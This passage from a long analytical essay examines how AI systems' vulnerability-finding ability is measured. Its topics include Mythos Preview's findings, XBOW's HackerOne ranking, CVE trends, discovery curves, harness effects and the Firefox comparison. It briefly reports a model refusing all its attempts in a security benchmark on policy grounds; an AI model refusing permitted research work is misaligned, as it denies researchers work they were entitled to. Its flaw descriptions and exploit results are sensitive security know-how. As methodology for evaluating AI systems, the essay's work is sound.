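When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities it had found, so Carlini and colleagues could discuss only a few. They argued that even this 1% gave a clear picture of a substantial leap in capability. The examples show what the model can do at its best but not what it typically does, because Carlini and colleagues chose three particularly interesting bugs to describe in detail, and because the bugs patched early tend to be serious or to have quick maintainers. Anthropic's disclosure policy also limits the pace of its reports to what maintainers can handle, and some maintainers have asked it to slow down. Projects with more volunteers will therefore tend to have more published findings.

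A company has more freedom when it also chooses the contest. In June 2025 the security company XBOW announced that its AI penetration tester, also called XBOW, had reached first place on the US leaderboard of HackerOne, a platform where organisations invite outsiders to look for flaws in their systems. Some organisations pay for valid reports, while others only acknowledge them.

According to CyberScoop's *Is XBOW’s success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?*, HackerOne awards reputation points based on the quantity and complexity of the bugs a hunter resolves, and separately scores each bug's impact from 1 to 50. The ranking did not measure how hard the flaws were to find, and someone who reports many modest flaws can therefore rank above someone who reports a few severe ones. HackerOne's co-founder Michiel Prins said that XBOW's results were closer to the many modest flaws,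 with a score of around 17, apparently on the impact scale.

XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* explains how the company chose its targets. HackerOne offered hundreds of thousands, too many for a start-up to search, so XBOW built a system to score them and went after those with the best expected return. The score used signals including login forms, firewalls, the number of pages the tool could reach and the technologies behind the site. XBOW also grouped sites that looked alike to avoid duplicate work. The company doesn't report how many sites the tool attacked without success, so we can't calculate how often it succeeds.

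The company does deserve credit for publishing what happened to its nearly 1,060 submissions.

| Status of the report | Number |
|---|---|
| Resolved by the organisation | 130 |
| Triaged: accepted, but mostly not resolved | 303 |
| New or awaiting review | 158 |
| Duplicate of an earlier report | 208 |
| Informative: no action needed | 209 |
| Not applicable, mostly withdrawn by XBOW | 36 |

Excluding the 158 reports still open, the organisations accepted 433 of 886, or 49%, as new and valid. That is a respectable result on live systems whose source code XBOW could not see. But the 49% figure does not fit the statement in the same post that programme owners had confirmed every submission as a real security issue. XBOW explains that many of the "informative" reports broke the organisations' own rules, for example because an organisation did not accept reports about other companies' software.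 NYU Tandon's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* gives another total, 285 vulnerabilities, without specifying which stage it refers to.

Much of the criticism concerned the type of flaw found. Casey Ellis, founder of the rival platform Bugcrowd, told CyberScoop that the vulnerabilities such tools find vary widely in impact but are relatively easy to test for and confirm automatically. Amélie Koran, a security practitioner, called most of XBOW's results "surface material". XBOW's own description of its methods supports Ellis. For example, the tool confirms cross-site scripting by opening the site in an automated browser and checking whether the planted code runs. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, an NYU professor who worked on XBOW, attributed its success to fixed checks of this kind and warned against trusting a language model's reports of vulnerabilities.

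The organisations rated XBOW's findings more favourably than its critics did. Of 885 reports submitted in 90 days, they classed 54 as critical, 242 as high, 524 as medium and 65 as low. Two thirds were medium or low, as Prins suggested, but nearly 300 were high or critical. XBOW's founder, Oege de Moor, denied that the findings were simple and promised to publish more complex examples.

Another complaint was that a funded company, whose staff guided the tool at the start and reviewed its reports at the end, had been ranked against individuals. HackerOne has since separated individual researchers from what it calls AI-powered collectives.

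In August, *XBOW on HackerOne* (Waisman, 2025) reported that the tool had also ranked first worldwide for the second quarter. Waisman wrote that this had decisively answered whether an autonomous hacker could match a human one, and that the company would stop trying to climb the leaderboard. XBOW had a commercial reason to stop, since it wanted to test customers' software before release. But a contestant who can stop at any time will tend to stop after a good quarter, so nobody sees whether the next one would have been worse. First place shows that XBOW's tool and staff could produce accepted reports faster than anyone else on the platform for a few months. It is weak evidence for Waisman's broader claim that AI can perform "at the highest level of security research".

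### Worldwide totals

Counting every published vulnerability (CVE) in the world is another way to avoid a company's choice of targets, but it makes the selection problem worse, because nobody knows how many searches took place, who carried them out, or how many found nothing. Commentators still often cite the rise in CVEs as evidence of what AI can now do.

Yearly CVE totals have risen. OSVDB, a now-closed vulnerability database, cited a study that counted 5,225 CVEs for 2012. For 2025, Bajaj and colleagues give 48,244, and other counts differ by a few dozen. SOCRadar's *CVE trends* (2026) gives monthly figures with growth rates, from which a 2024 total can be calculated. The figures for 2026 come from Gamblin's *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (2026), Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026) and Abdullahi's *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*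 (2026).

| Period | Total | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 5,225 | OSVDB |
| 2024 | about 39,900 | Calculated from SOCRadar |
| 2025 | 48,244 | Bajaj and colleagues |
| 2026, to 30 April | 20,293 | Gamblin |
| 2026, to 27 July | 45,207 | Business Standard |
| 2026, to 18 November | over 100,000 | Abdullahi |

The last figure is hard to reconcile with the others. Gamblin's and SOCRadar's monthly counts add up to about 56,000 by the end of August. To pass 100,000 by mid-November, the monthly rate would have had to rise from about 10,500 in August to about 17,000 in the autumn. That may have happened, or the sources may count differently.

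Early in the year, the number of published CVEs rose mainly for clerical reasons. Gamblin compared January to April with the same months of 2025 and found that CVEs issued by GitHub had risen from 785 to 4,313. That increase accounts for more than half of the worldwide growth. GitHub had enlarged its team and was assigning CVEs to old advisories that had never had one. VulnCheck went from 26 to 837 by giving identifiers to vulnerabilities that no other organisation had claimed. Over the same months Patchstack, which catalogues flaws in add-ons for the website software WordPress, issued 1,391 fewer. None of these changes required anyone to find more or fewer flaws. Epoch AI's *Cyber Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that charts of CVEs use publication dates, so a flaw found years ago can appear as part of this year's surge.

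The number of organisations that can assign CVEs has also grown, reaching 502 by the end of March according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). A single new issuer's policy can change the totals. The Linux kernel project became an issuer in February 2024 and, as Epoch AI describes, began to assign CVEs to thousands of backported bug fixes (fixes copied into older versions of the kernel), which produced a high number of reports in 2024 and 2025. The Stack lists the Linux kernel as the product with the most CVEs in 2025, and notes that a high count can be a sign of many reviewers or a mature security programme.

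Staff availability also limits how much gets published. *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (Help Net Security, 2026) attributes many dips to staff being ill or on holiday. In November 2025, SOCRadar's count was 25% lower than a year earlier, and a month later it was 60% higher. Software can't have changed that much in a few weeks. The article also attributes growth to there being more software and to some open-source projects getting serious security attention for the first time. More reporters would raise the total too, even if they all used last year's tools.

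AI may still have had a substantial effect. Gamblin estimated at the end of April that AI had discovered under 1% of CVEs, but he could count only those publicly attributed to an AI system. Since then the growth has sped up in a way that cataloguing old advisories can't easily explain. SOCRadar's monthly totals were 44% above the previous year's in April, 116% above in June and 190% above in August. Business Standard reports that Oracle fixed 1,449 vulnerabilities in its July update, up from 309 a year earlier, and that one update to Google's Chrome browser fixed 433, compared with 11 in an equivalent update. Google itself had reported 401 of the 433.

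The Chrome figures are probably the best evidence in the worldwide data that AI tools now find far more flaws, because they cover one product from one company. But Chrome's director of engineering credited both advances in AI models and a corresponding investment, and outsiders can't tell from the number of fixes how much each contributed.

### Attributing CVEs to an AI system

CVE records don't reliably show who or what found each flaw, so researchers can't use them to remove the unrelated growth. In April, VulnCheck tried to identify Anthropic's discoveries by searching the whole CVE database for the company's name, and found 75 records. Of these, 35 described flaws in Anthropic's own products or in software connected to them, such as the coding tool Claude Code. The other 40 credited Anthropic's researchers or their collaborators with a discovery, and 28 of those were for flaws in Firefox.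 VulnCheck could explicitly tie only one record to Project Glasswing, the one for the FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had described at the launch.

VulnCheck concluded that the publicly attributable impact of Glasswing had so far been limited. That was accurate in April, but it covered only findings that could be publicly linked to the project. Most findings were still secret then. The organisations that issue CVEs fill in the credits as they like, and some credits name only a person. A company that used Mythos Preview to find a flaw in its own product had no duty to mention the model. The search could also overstate Glasswing's impact, since the one OpenSSL entry credits two researchers from another company, Aisle, alongside one from Anthropic.

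By 9 November, Garrity had traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic, less than 0.5% of the year's total. That percentage doesn't measure AI's share of discoveries, because it leaves out anything Anthropic's partners found without crediting the model and everything people found with other companies' models.

### Fixing the choices in advance

Searchers could remove much of this uncertainty by choosing their targets before they start and writing down the projects, the exact version of each, the kinds of flaw that count, the budget and the end date. Setting the end date in advance would also stop a company from ending a contest when it happened to be ahead. Anthropic could publish a hash of its target list, as it does for each finding. The list would stay secret during the search, and readers could check afterwards that Anthropic had not added or removed any projects.

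Carlini and colleagues describe an internal test in which they regularly run Anthropic's models on about 1,000 projects from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software. They do one run on each of roughly 7,000 entry points (places where data enters a program). Mythos Preview caused a crash in slightly more than 600 runs, so about nine in ten produced none. The test counts only crashes and covers only projects that someone has prepared for fuzzing. It is unclear whether these are the same projects as the 1,000 or more in the disclosure programme.

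A developer can still choose a fixed list of projects that makes its model look good, and random sampling would prevent that. The developer could define a population, such as all open-source packages above a certain number of downloads, and draw 100 of them at random. If the model found a confirmed vulnerability in 30, it could be expected to find one in about 30% of the whole population, give or take nine percentage points. A few projects can account for most of the findings, so the developer should also publish how the findings were distributed across projects, and should sample neglected and well-audited projects separately. Within a project, searching a few randomly chosen files as well as those the model ranked highest would show how much the ranking had missed.

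Publishing the searches that found nothing would have the fewest drawbacks. There is good reason not to name projects with many unpatched flaws, since attackers would know where to look, but Anthropic could publish counts without names. It could state how many projects it had scanned and how many had yielded zero, 1 to 5, 6 to 20, or more than 20 candidates, along with the number of runs spent on each group. Readers could then see whether the 37,966 candidates came from most of the projects or from a small number of very weak ones.

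## Search effort, human help and comparisons on the same code

The third premise is that readers know how much effort and human help went into a search. Either can change a count by more than a better model does, but developers publish much less about them than about the findings. Even a complete list of the projects searched, including those where the model found nothing, would not show how many times the model tried.

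### The discovery curve

Let *p*ᵢ be the chance that one run of the model finds vulnerability *i*. One run misses it with probability 1 − *p*ᵢ, and *n* independent runs all miss it with probability (1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ. The chance that at least one run finds it is whatever remains. Adding up these chances for all *S* vulnerabilities in the codebase gives the expected number of distinct findings after *n* runs:

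$$E[D(n)] = \sum_{i=1}^{S} \left[1 - (1 - p_i)^n\right]$$

In a hypothetical codebase with 100 flaws, 10 are easy to find and 90 are hard. Each run has a 20% chance of finding any given easy flaw and a 0.2% chance of finding any given hard one.

| Runs | Easy flaws found | Hard flaws found | Total | Total if every *p* doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 2 | 4 |
| 10 | 8.9 | 1.8 | 11 | 13 |
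| 100 | 10.0 | 16.3 | 26 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 77.8 | 88 | 98 |

In ten runs the model finds most of the easy flaws and almost none of the hard ones. In a thousand runs it finds 88 flaws. A model twice as likely to find each flaw per run finds only 13 in ten runs. For hard flaws, doubling the chance per run has nearly the same effect as doubling the number of runs, so a developer can often make up for a weaker model by paying for more runs. Someone who saw 88 findings from one developer and 13 from another, without knowing the number of runs, would pick the weaker model as the more capable one.

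Even when two models get the same number of runs, the measured gap between them depends on that number. The better model finds twice as many flaws as the other in a single run, 26% more in ten runs, 51% more in a hundred, and 12% more in a thousand, when it has few left to find.

Spending more on runs won't help a model that has no chance of finding a flaw, perhaps because it doesn't understand the protocol involved. *Discovery or Memorization?* (2026) has some evidence of this from a test of AI agents on business-logic flaws, which are mistakes in the rules an application enforces. The main test allowed 20 minutes and $5 per attempt. When the researchers raised those limits for ten hard tasks, eight of 160 attempts succeeded and seven of the tasks remained unsolved. Five of the eight successes finished within the old limits, so the extra attempts helped more than the higher limits. GPT-6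 Astra refused all 20 of its attempts on policy grounds, and the researchers left it unranked. Counting its findings would have given it a score of zero, which would not have measured its ability.

The formula assumes that every run is equally likely to find a given flaw. Carlini and colleagues searched the most promising files first, so their real curve should rise faster at the start and flatten sooner.

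### The rising cost of the next find

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured how vulnerability discovery slows down, using two well-known fuzzers, AFL and libFuzzer. Twice as many machines find the same bugs in half the time, but finding each additional vulnerability in the same time takes exponentially more machines. They compare this to collecting baseball cards, where the first few are easy to get and each new one is harder to find.

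The formula gives the same result if the chances of detection span many orders of magnitude. If ten flaws each have a 1 in 10 chance of being found in a run, another ten have a 1 in 100 chance, another ten a 1 in 1,000 chance, and so on, then each tenfold increase in runs adds only about ten findings.

AI searches have diminishing returns too, though it isn't clear that they are as severe. In *The History Is the Detector* (2026), researchers had an AI agent scan the same version of Pillow, a Python image library, ten times with identical settings. Each scan reported between 125 and 147 suspect locations, and the ten together reported 243 different locations. On average, the second scan added 32 new locations, the third added 18, and later scans added fewer still. Only 56 locations appeared in all ten scans. These were the agent's own judgements, and the researchers caution that reporting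 more locations over repeated runs may not mean finding proportionally more real vulnerabilities.

Some of the extra findings from repeated runs are probably noise. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), a test by Snyk, which sells a code scanner, ran each model five times on the same code. Of the models' findings that Snyk's own scanner also reported, 85% appeared in all five runs. Of the 161 other reports, 80 appeared in only one run and 22 in all five. Some of the 80 may be hard flaws that the model finds only occasionally, and others may be mistakes. The test also treated reports on different lines of code as different findings, so it may have counted some flaws more than once.

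The clearest curves come from *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026), which gave seven models equal budgets of output tokens (the small pieces of text a model writes) on the same 12 targets. One model, Sol, found 51 distinct bugs in its first million tokens per target and 116 by the end of its third million. Its average rate fell by about a third after the first million, a much gentler decline than an exponential law might suggest. In the third million, Opus found 14 more bugs, Kimi eight, GLM five and Luna none.

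These differences show that ability still matters when effort is equal, and that you can't always tell from a model's total whether it is still finding bugs or has stopped. Across the 84 searches, the number of bugs a model found had almost no correlation with the number of functions it inspected (−0.04) and only a weak correlation with the number of test runs (0.29).

Böhme and Falk's law may not fully apply to AI systems. A random fuzzer can't reason about which parts of a program it has neglected, but people can give an AI system a list of what it has already found and tell it to look elsewhere, which changes the chances of a new discovery from one run to the next. However, a thousand runs is a very short search by the standards of fuzzing, so an AI search of that length may not have reached the part of the curve where each new discovery takes many more runs.

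### What a finding costs

The search cost per finding depends on when the search stopped, although it looks like a fairer measure than a raw count. At $20 per run, the search in the example above costs an average of about $19 per finding after ten runs and $228 after a thousand. The next finding would cost over $800. A developer who stops early, with only the easy flaws, will therefore report the lowest cost per finding.

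Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* treats when to stop fuzzing as an economic decision that weighs the cost of more fuzzing against the expected cost of responding to the bugs left in the product. A company with more to lose from those bugs should therefore search for longer, and it will report more findings at a higher average cost per finding, even with the same tool.

In the Windows tests, DeepSeek had the lowest cost per distinct bug, at $11, but it found only 19. Sol's first 51 cost about $29 each. Grok found 25, but the researchers estimated that these would earn $57,500 in bounties, compared with $68,000 for DeepSeek's 19. DeepSeek's bugs also cost a twentieth as much to find as Grok's. DeepSeek may be the best choice for a project with little money, but cost per bug doesn't measure how many bugs a model can find.

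Carlini and colleagues spent just under $20,000 on about a thousand runs searching OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The run that found the most critical vulnerability cost under $50. The search also produced several dozen other findings. If that means between three and five dozen, the average cost was about $330 to $550 per finding.

The $50 price is known only in hindsight. If a run costs *c* on average and succeeds with probability *p*, a success takes 1/*p* runs on average, so its expected cost is *c*/*p*. One success in a thousand runs suggests that *p* is about 0.001, and with *c* at about $20, the expected cost is the full $20,000. This estimate is rough because it rests on a single success. If the runs were interchangeable, a 95% confidence interval for *p* would run from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180, which corresponds to an expected cost between $3,600 and $790,000.

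The runs weren't really interchangeable, since each one worked on a particular file. Further runs on the file containing the vulnerability might well have found it again for about $50 each, but the searchers learned which file that was by paying for all the other runs.

The team also spent about $10,000 on several hundred runs over FFmpeg, which found several important vulnerabilities besides the one from 2010. These sums appear to cover only the runs, not the time people spent building the harness and checking the results.

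### Model, harness and people

Bajaj and colleagues found that AI agents were most effective when they worked in several steps, from studying the target to testing each suspected flaw, rather than from a single request to find vulnerabilities. They based this on their experience and did not run a controlled comparison.

*Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* (Lee, Kim and Zhang, 2026) compares AI systems on the same 20 Windows components. One of them, SLYP, is a structured pipeline built for the paper to find flaws in commercial software without its source code. SLYP found all 64 vulnerable functions, while the general-purpose coding agents Codex and Claude Code, with default settings, found 61 and 49. SLYP then produced a crash that a debugger could verify in 67.5% of cases, while the default coding agents produced none.

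Codex would therefore look almost as good as the specialised pipeline if suspected vulnerabilities were counted, but useless if only demonstrated crashes were. The difference in crashes came largely from the tools. When Lee and colleagues gave the coding agents the tools they had built for SLYP, the agents became competitive at producing crashes. The gap between Codex and Claude Code is harder to interpret because they normally use different companies' models as well as different harnesses.

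*How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) kept the harness fixed and changed the model. It ran 24 model configurations twice each and identified 265 distinct security flaws and 511 other defects. GLM-5.3 had the highest average, with 312 findings, followed by GLM-5.3-Flash with 226.5, Opus 5 with 214 and Qwen 3.8, which has 27 billion parameters, with 197. These totals evidently include ordinary defects, so a model could rank highly by reporting many minor ones. They still show that models differ considerably in the same harness, and that a small model can come close to a large one on a simple count.

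People can contribute at every stage. Bajaj and colleagues report about 200 distinct crashes in the Linux kernel from what they call LLM-assisted methods. In the case they describe most fully, the agent identified functions that might interfere with one another and directed a fuzzer towards them. The fuzzer eventually produced a crash, and the agent spent several hours working out the cause. The team then tried to turn the flaw into an exploit, a working attack. The agent was stuck for two days until a human expert found a way around the obstacle using an unrelated part of the kernel. If this flaw were announced only as found and exploited by AI, readers would not learn that a fuzzer and a human expert had contributed.

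Other searches needed much less guidance. Carlini and colleagues say that Mythos Preview found almost all its vulnerabilities with no human intervention after the first prompt. They also report that Anthropic engineers without formal security training asked the model to find a serious vulnerability in the evening and had a working exploit the next morning. This is good evidence that the model doesn't need expert guidance. People still chose the software, built the harness and checked the results, and that work affects the count even if nobody intervenes during a run.

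### Firefox: 22 and 271

Two Claude models searched Firefox within a few months of each other, and Mozilla judged the findings of both. Their results are therefore one of the best public comparisons of an older model with a newer one.

Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) describe in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* how they searched Firefox for vulnerabilities with Claude Opus 4.6. They started with the JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs programs from websites, because they could analyse it separately from the rest of the browser. After twenty minutes the model reported a memory error. Three Anthropic researchers checked it before sending it to Mozilla, and by then the model had found 50 more inputs that caused crashes. Mozilla asked the team to send everything without checking each one. Over two weeks the team scanned nearly 6,000 C++ files and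 submitted 112 reports.

Only 22 of the 112 bugs were vulnerabilities. According to Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic's Red Team*, the other 90 included assertion failures, in which the program stops because one of its own checks has failed. Fuzzers often find these, but the model also found kinds of logic error that fuzzers had missed.

Mozilla then built its own harness on top of its fuzzing infrastructure, which let the model write and run a test for each bug it suspected. In Mozilla's earlier experiments, models such as GPT-4 had only read the code and had produced too many false reports to be practical. Engineers first used the new harness with Opus 4.6, watching the model work and adjusting the prompts and logic. They then ran it on many virtual machines at once, each searching one file. When Mythos Preview became available, Mozilla could put it straight into a working pipeline.

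The figures for Opus 4.6 in this table come from the Firefox 148 advisory, in which Mozilla (2026) credits 22 CVEs to Anthropic's team.

| | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Release with the fixes | Firefox 148, 24 February 2026 | Firefox 150, 21 April 2026 |
| Vulnerabilities | 22 | 271 |
| High severity | 14 (64%) | 180 (66%) |
| Moderate severity | 7 (32%) | 80 (30%) |
| Low severity | 1 (5%) | 11 (4%) |
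| CVEs | 22, one for each | Three, shared with other internally found bugs |
| Harness | Anthropic's | Mozilla's |
| Published effort | Two weeks, nearly 6,000 files | No number of runs, tokens or dollars |

The number of vulnerabilities found rose about twelvefold, but the mix of severities barely changed. The newer model, or the new harness, found more vulnerabilities in every severity class. A larger search of the same kind would explain this at least as well as a new kind of ability would, although severity is a poor guide to how hard a flaw was to find.

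Counting CVEs would have reversed the comparison. Mozilla (2026) credits three CVEs to Anthropic's team in the Firefox 150 advisory, but these were for separate reports the team had sent earlier. Mozilla grouped the 271 vulnerabilities under three other CVEs, as it does with bugs its own staff find. Those three CVEs cover 316 bugs, including some found by fuzzing, manual inspection and other models.

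Comparing these two searches avoids several problems with comparing Firefox and curl. The code was mostly the same, and the same organisation decided what counted as a vulnerability, using the same severity scale. Mozilla says Firefox was "not selected at random", because it is a widely used and closely examined project, but that choice applied to both models. The order of the searches probably put Mythos Preview at a disadvantage, since Mozilla had already fixed the 22 vulnerabilities that Opus 4.6 found, which were likely among the easier ones to find.

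Most of the remaining differences favoured Mythos Preview. Specialists had built its harness for Firefox and adjusted it over many trials. Over 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's wider effort to fix the bugs and build the pipeline. A large staff can handle many reports and so keep searching, although the patches themselves didn't help the model find anything. In terms of the discovery curve, Mozilla may have used a better model, raised every *p* with a better harness and made many more runs, all at once.

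The two searches also differed in scope. Mozilla began its own search with sandbox escapes, flaws that let an attacker break out of the restricted process in which Firefox runs a website. It let the model assume an attacker already controlled that process, as it does for human researchers who report bugs for a reward. None of the 22 entries credited to Anthropic in Firefox 148 has "sandbox escape" in its title, although several from other people do. Some of the 271 may therefore come from an area Opus 4.6 hardly searched the first time.

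Mozilla's monthly totals give a rough idea of how Mythos Preview compared with other models in the same pipeline. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Besides the 271 from Mythos Preview, outsiders reported 41 and Mozilla found 111 internally. About a third of the 111 also came from Mythos Preview, a third from other models, and a third from methods such as fuzzing. That makes about 308 for Mythos Preview and 37 for the other models. The eightfold difference doesn't measure their relative ability, because Mozilla hasn't published how many runs each model had and probably used the strongest one most.

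Other organisations' before-and-after comparisons have the same weakness. Anthropic reported in May that several Glasswing partners were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which runs part of the internet's infrastructure, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. A company that has just gained access to a much-publicised model is likely to put more people and money into looking for bugs, which would raise its rate even with an older model.

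Mozilla could do a great deal to settle the question by using its current harness to run Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview the same number of times on the same version of Firefox. It has already used both models in its pipeline.

### Both models on fixed targets

Anthropic has published results from several tests of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview on the same tasks. Carlini and colleagues' OSS-Fuzz test comes closest to a search for new vulnerabilities. They graded the worst crash in each run from tier 1 (a basic crash) to tier 5 (complete control of the program). The other tests measure exploitation. Cheng and colleagues report results from two outside benchmarks, ExploitGym and ExploitBench, in which models try to turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks.

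| Test | Limit for each model | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes in open-source projects | One run per entry point | 150–175 at tier 1, about 100 at tier 2, one at tier 3 | 595 at tiers 1 and 2, a handful at tiers 3 and 4, ten at tier 5 |
| Exploits for Firefox 147 flaws | 250 attempts | 2 | 181 |
| ExploitGym, 898 vulnerabilities | Two hours per task | 15 | 157 |
| ExploitBench, 41 vulnerabilities | 300 turns per attempt | 0 | 21 |

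In the crash test, Mythos Preview succeeded two to four times as often as Opus 4.6, depending on whether the tier 1 figure for Opus 4.6 already includes its tier 2 crashes. The increase in Firefox was twelvefold. If the same ratio held there, the harness, the number of runs and the staff would account for the remaining factor of roughly three to six. This comparison is rough because the ratio between two models changes along the discovery curve, as the first example showed, and a single run mostly finds the easier flaws. The newer model's advantage could be greater on harder flaws, as the difference at tier 5 suggests.

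The exploit results are more dramatic, but they don't show how much better the model is at finding flaws. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* notes that every Firefox attempt began with a crash that someone had already found, that the test removed the browser's sandbox and other defences, and that nobody outside Anthropic had replicated it. A model could improve ninetyfold at turning crashes into exploits while improving much less at finding crashes. Ben Asher and colleagues had already concluded that Opus 4.6 was much better at finding bugs than at exploiting them, which left it far more room to improve at exploitation.

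The two outside benchmarks deserve somewhat more trust because other researchers designed them. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, but the creators of ExploitBench checked Anthropic's results and the full records of the attempts. ExploitBench also provides a small example of how a harness can affect results. Only Mythos Preview reached the benchmark's highest level with the standard harness. One other model reached that level, on two of the 41 vulnerabilities, using its developer's private harness.

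### A fair comparison

Researchers comparing two models on real code should give both the same commit (one exact version of the project), so that neither searches code where maintainers have already fixed vulnerabilities the other found. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview could both search a version of Firefox from before the fixes in Firefox 148. Neither model should have seen the later fixes or advisories in training, and the harness should have no internet access, so the models can't look them up.

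The models also need equal budgets, which researchers can measure in dollars, runs or tokens. With equal dollars, a cheaper model gets more runs, while equal runs favour a model that works longer on each attempt. Equal tokens remove the effect of price, but results still depend on how much each model writes before it acts. No single choice is correct, but researchers can record all three during the search. They should also count distinct confirmed findings at several points, as the researchers did in the Windows tests, to show whether one model overtakes another.

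Using the same harness removes one difference but can introduce a bias, because engineers may have tuned it to one of the models. A better design tests each model in two harnesses, one simple and one specialised. These invented numbers show how that could separate the causes of a twelvefold increase:

| | Simple harness | Specialised harness |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 20 | 80 |
| Newer model | 60 | 240 |

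Here the newer model finds three times as many flaws in either harness, and the specialised harness finds four times as many with either model. Someone who saw only the 20 and the 240, as with Firefox, could not tell how much of the increase came from the model and how much from the harness. Results from a real test may be less tidy. If only the newer model can make use of the specialised harness, part of the increase comes from the combination and cannot be attributed to either alone.

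When two models are compared, people should contribute only before the search begins or after it ends. They can write the prompts and choose the files in advance, for example. If someone has to intervene during the search, they should record what they did and how long it took. Each search should also be repeated, because identical scans by the same model differed by as much as 22 findings in the Pillow experiment. If two models were run once each, a difference of that size would be very weak evidence that one is more capable.

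For triage, researchers should pool the candidates from both models, remove the models' names and present the reports in random order. Otherwise a reviewer who expects more from the newer model may spend more time on its reports or accept a doubtful one. Writing style can also reveal which model wrote a report, so researchers should first convert the reports to a common format. Reviewers then judge validity and severity, and match duplicates across the whole pool. If they can't review every report, they should check a random sample from each model rather than the most convincing reports. Researchers should record refusals and technical crashes in separate columns, since neither is a failed attempt to find a flaw.

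## How hard each finding was

The fourth premise is that the findings were hard. A count gives easy and hard findings equal weight, even if two models search the same code with the same budget. The code doesn't directly show how hard a flaw was to find, so developers usually support this premise with another fact about the flaw, such as its age or the earlier testing that missed it.

Two flaws that Anthropic presented with Mythos Preview in April 2026 are useful for checking these signs, because several groups have since shown them to other models. One is in the code FreeBSD uses to share files over a network. According to *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort's post for his security company AISLE, the program accepts credentials of up to 400 bytes from the network and copies them into a 128-byte space without checking whether they fit. Other data already fills part of that space,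 leaving fewer than 100 bytes.

The other flaw is in OpenBSD's handling of selective acknowledgements, messages in which a computer lists the stretches of data it has received. OpenBSD keeps a list of "holes", the stretches the receiver hasn't acknowledged yet. Carlini and colleagues explain that the code checks the end of each acknowledged stretch but not the start. If one message removes the only hole and adds a new one, the program writes through a null pointer and the machine crashes.

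That requires the start of the stretch to be both below the hole and above everything acknowledged so far, which would be impossible if the position numbers didn't wrap round to zero. They are 32 bits long, and OpenBSD compares two of them by subtracting one from the other and checking the sign, so a start about 2³¹ away from the real data satisfies both conditions. To find the flaw, a reader has to connect the missing check, the wraparound and the empty pointer.

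### Signs that can mislead

The OpenBSD flaw was 27 years old when Mythos Preview found it. Age suggests difficulty if many capable people read the code in the meantime, but a flaw can also grow old because nobody looked. In April, GPT-5.4-nano, then OpenAI's smallest and cheapest model, found a memory error about 26 years old in FreeBSD's networking code. Fort, in *System Over Model*, then gave the same file to six models, including that one, and they found the error in 17 of 19 runs. The two flaws are almost the same age, but the FreeBSD one was easy for any model that opened the right file. (FreeBSD's security team was still assessing its severity when Fort published.)

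Surviving years of fuzzing is better evidence that a flaw was hard to find, but only that it was hard for a fuzzer. Anthropic reported that automated tools had run the faulty line in FFmpeg five million times without detecting the problem. The line fails only on a frame with 65,536 slices, which random changes to a video almost never produce. Human reviewers missed the flaw too, but nobody knows how many had read those lines closely.

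The OpenBSD flaw was harder to find than the FreeBSD flaw, even though it is less severe. The FreeBSD flaw gives a stranger complete control of the machine, while the OpenBSD flaw only crashes it. When Fort showed the two pieces of code to eight cheap models, all eight spotted the FreeBSD flaw, but only one fully worked out the OpenBSD flaw.

A bounty, the reward a company pays for reporting a flaw, has a similar weakness. Companies usually pay "per valid report", as *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) puts it, and have no reason to pay more because a flaw took longer to find. In the Windows kernel tests, DeepSeek's bugs were worth more in bounties than Grok's but cost far less to find. Part of the difference in cost came from the models' prices, but the bounties clearly didn't rise with the cost of the search.

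Programming language is more informative. A later test on 95 flaws found that flaws in C are harder for AI systems, on average, than flaws in JavaScript. The FreeBSD flaw is in C code, though, and is a textbook error. Cloudflare saw more false positives in projects written in languages that don't protect memory, so a long list of candidates from a C program may contain many mistakes. Programs written in memory-safe languages can still contain memory errors. Mythos Preview found one in a program for running virtual machines, in an operation that the language's protections didn't cover.

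The number of places in the code that a searcher must understand together doesn't measure how hard the reasoning is. The OpenBSD flaw sits in a single function, so it would count as easy by that measure, but the reasoning it required was difficult. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) gave that function to five models, eight times each, and asked them to find the vulnerability. At most four of the 40 answers contained all three parts of the explanation, and at least one of those four ended by calling the code safe.

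### Difficulty as a number

Test designers have the same problem with exam questions, and many of them use item response theory. It gives each test-taker an ability, *θ*, and each question a difficulty, *b*, and estimates both from who answered what. For vulnerabilities, the simplest version gives the chance that a searcher finds a flaw as

$$P(\text{find}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

A searcher whose ability equals the flaw's difficulty has a 50% chance of finding it. Each additional point of ability multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Both figures assume a fixed harness and budget, since changing either can change the result.

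Suppose a codebase has 100 easy flaws with *b* = 0 and 100 hard ones with *b* = 4.

| Ability *θ* | Easy flaws found | Hard flaws found | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 2 | 52 |
| 2 | 88 | 12 | 100 |
| 4 | 98 | 50 | 148 |

When ability rises from 0 to 2, the count nearly doubles, but the number of hard findings rises more than sixfold. Someone who sees only the totals would miss this, because 88 of the 100 findings at ability 2 are still easy. Going from 2 to 4 also adds 48 findings, but 38 of these are hard, compared with 10 in the first step.

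The same count can also come from very different searchers. All three of these are expected to find 100 flaws:
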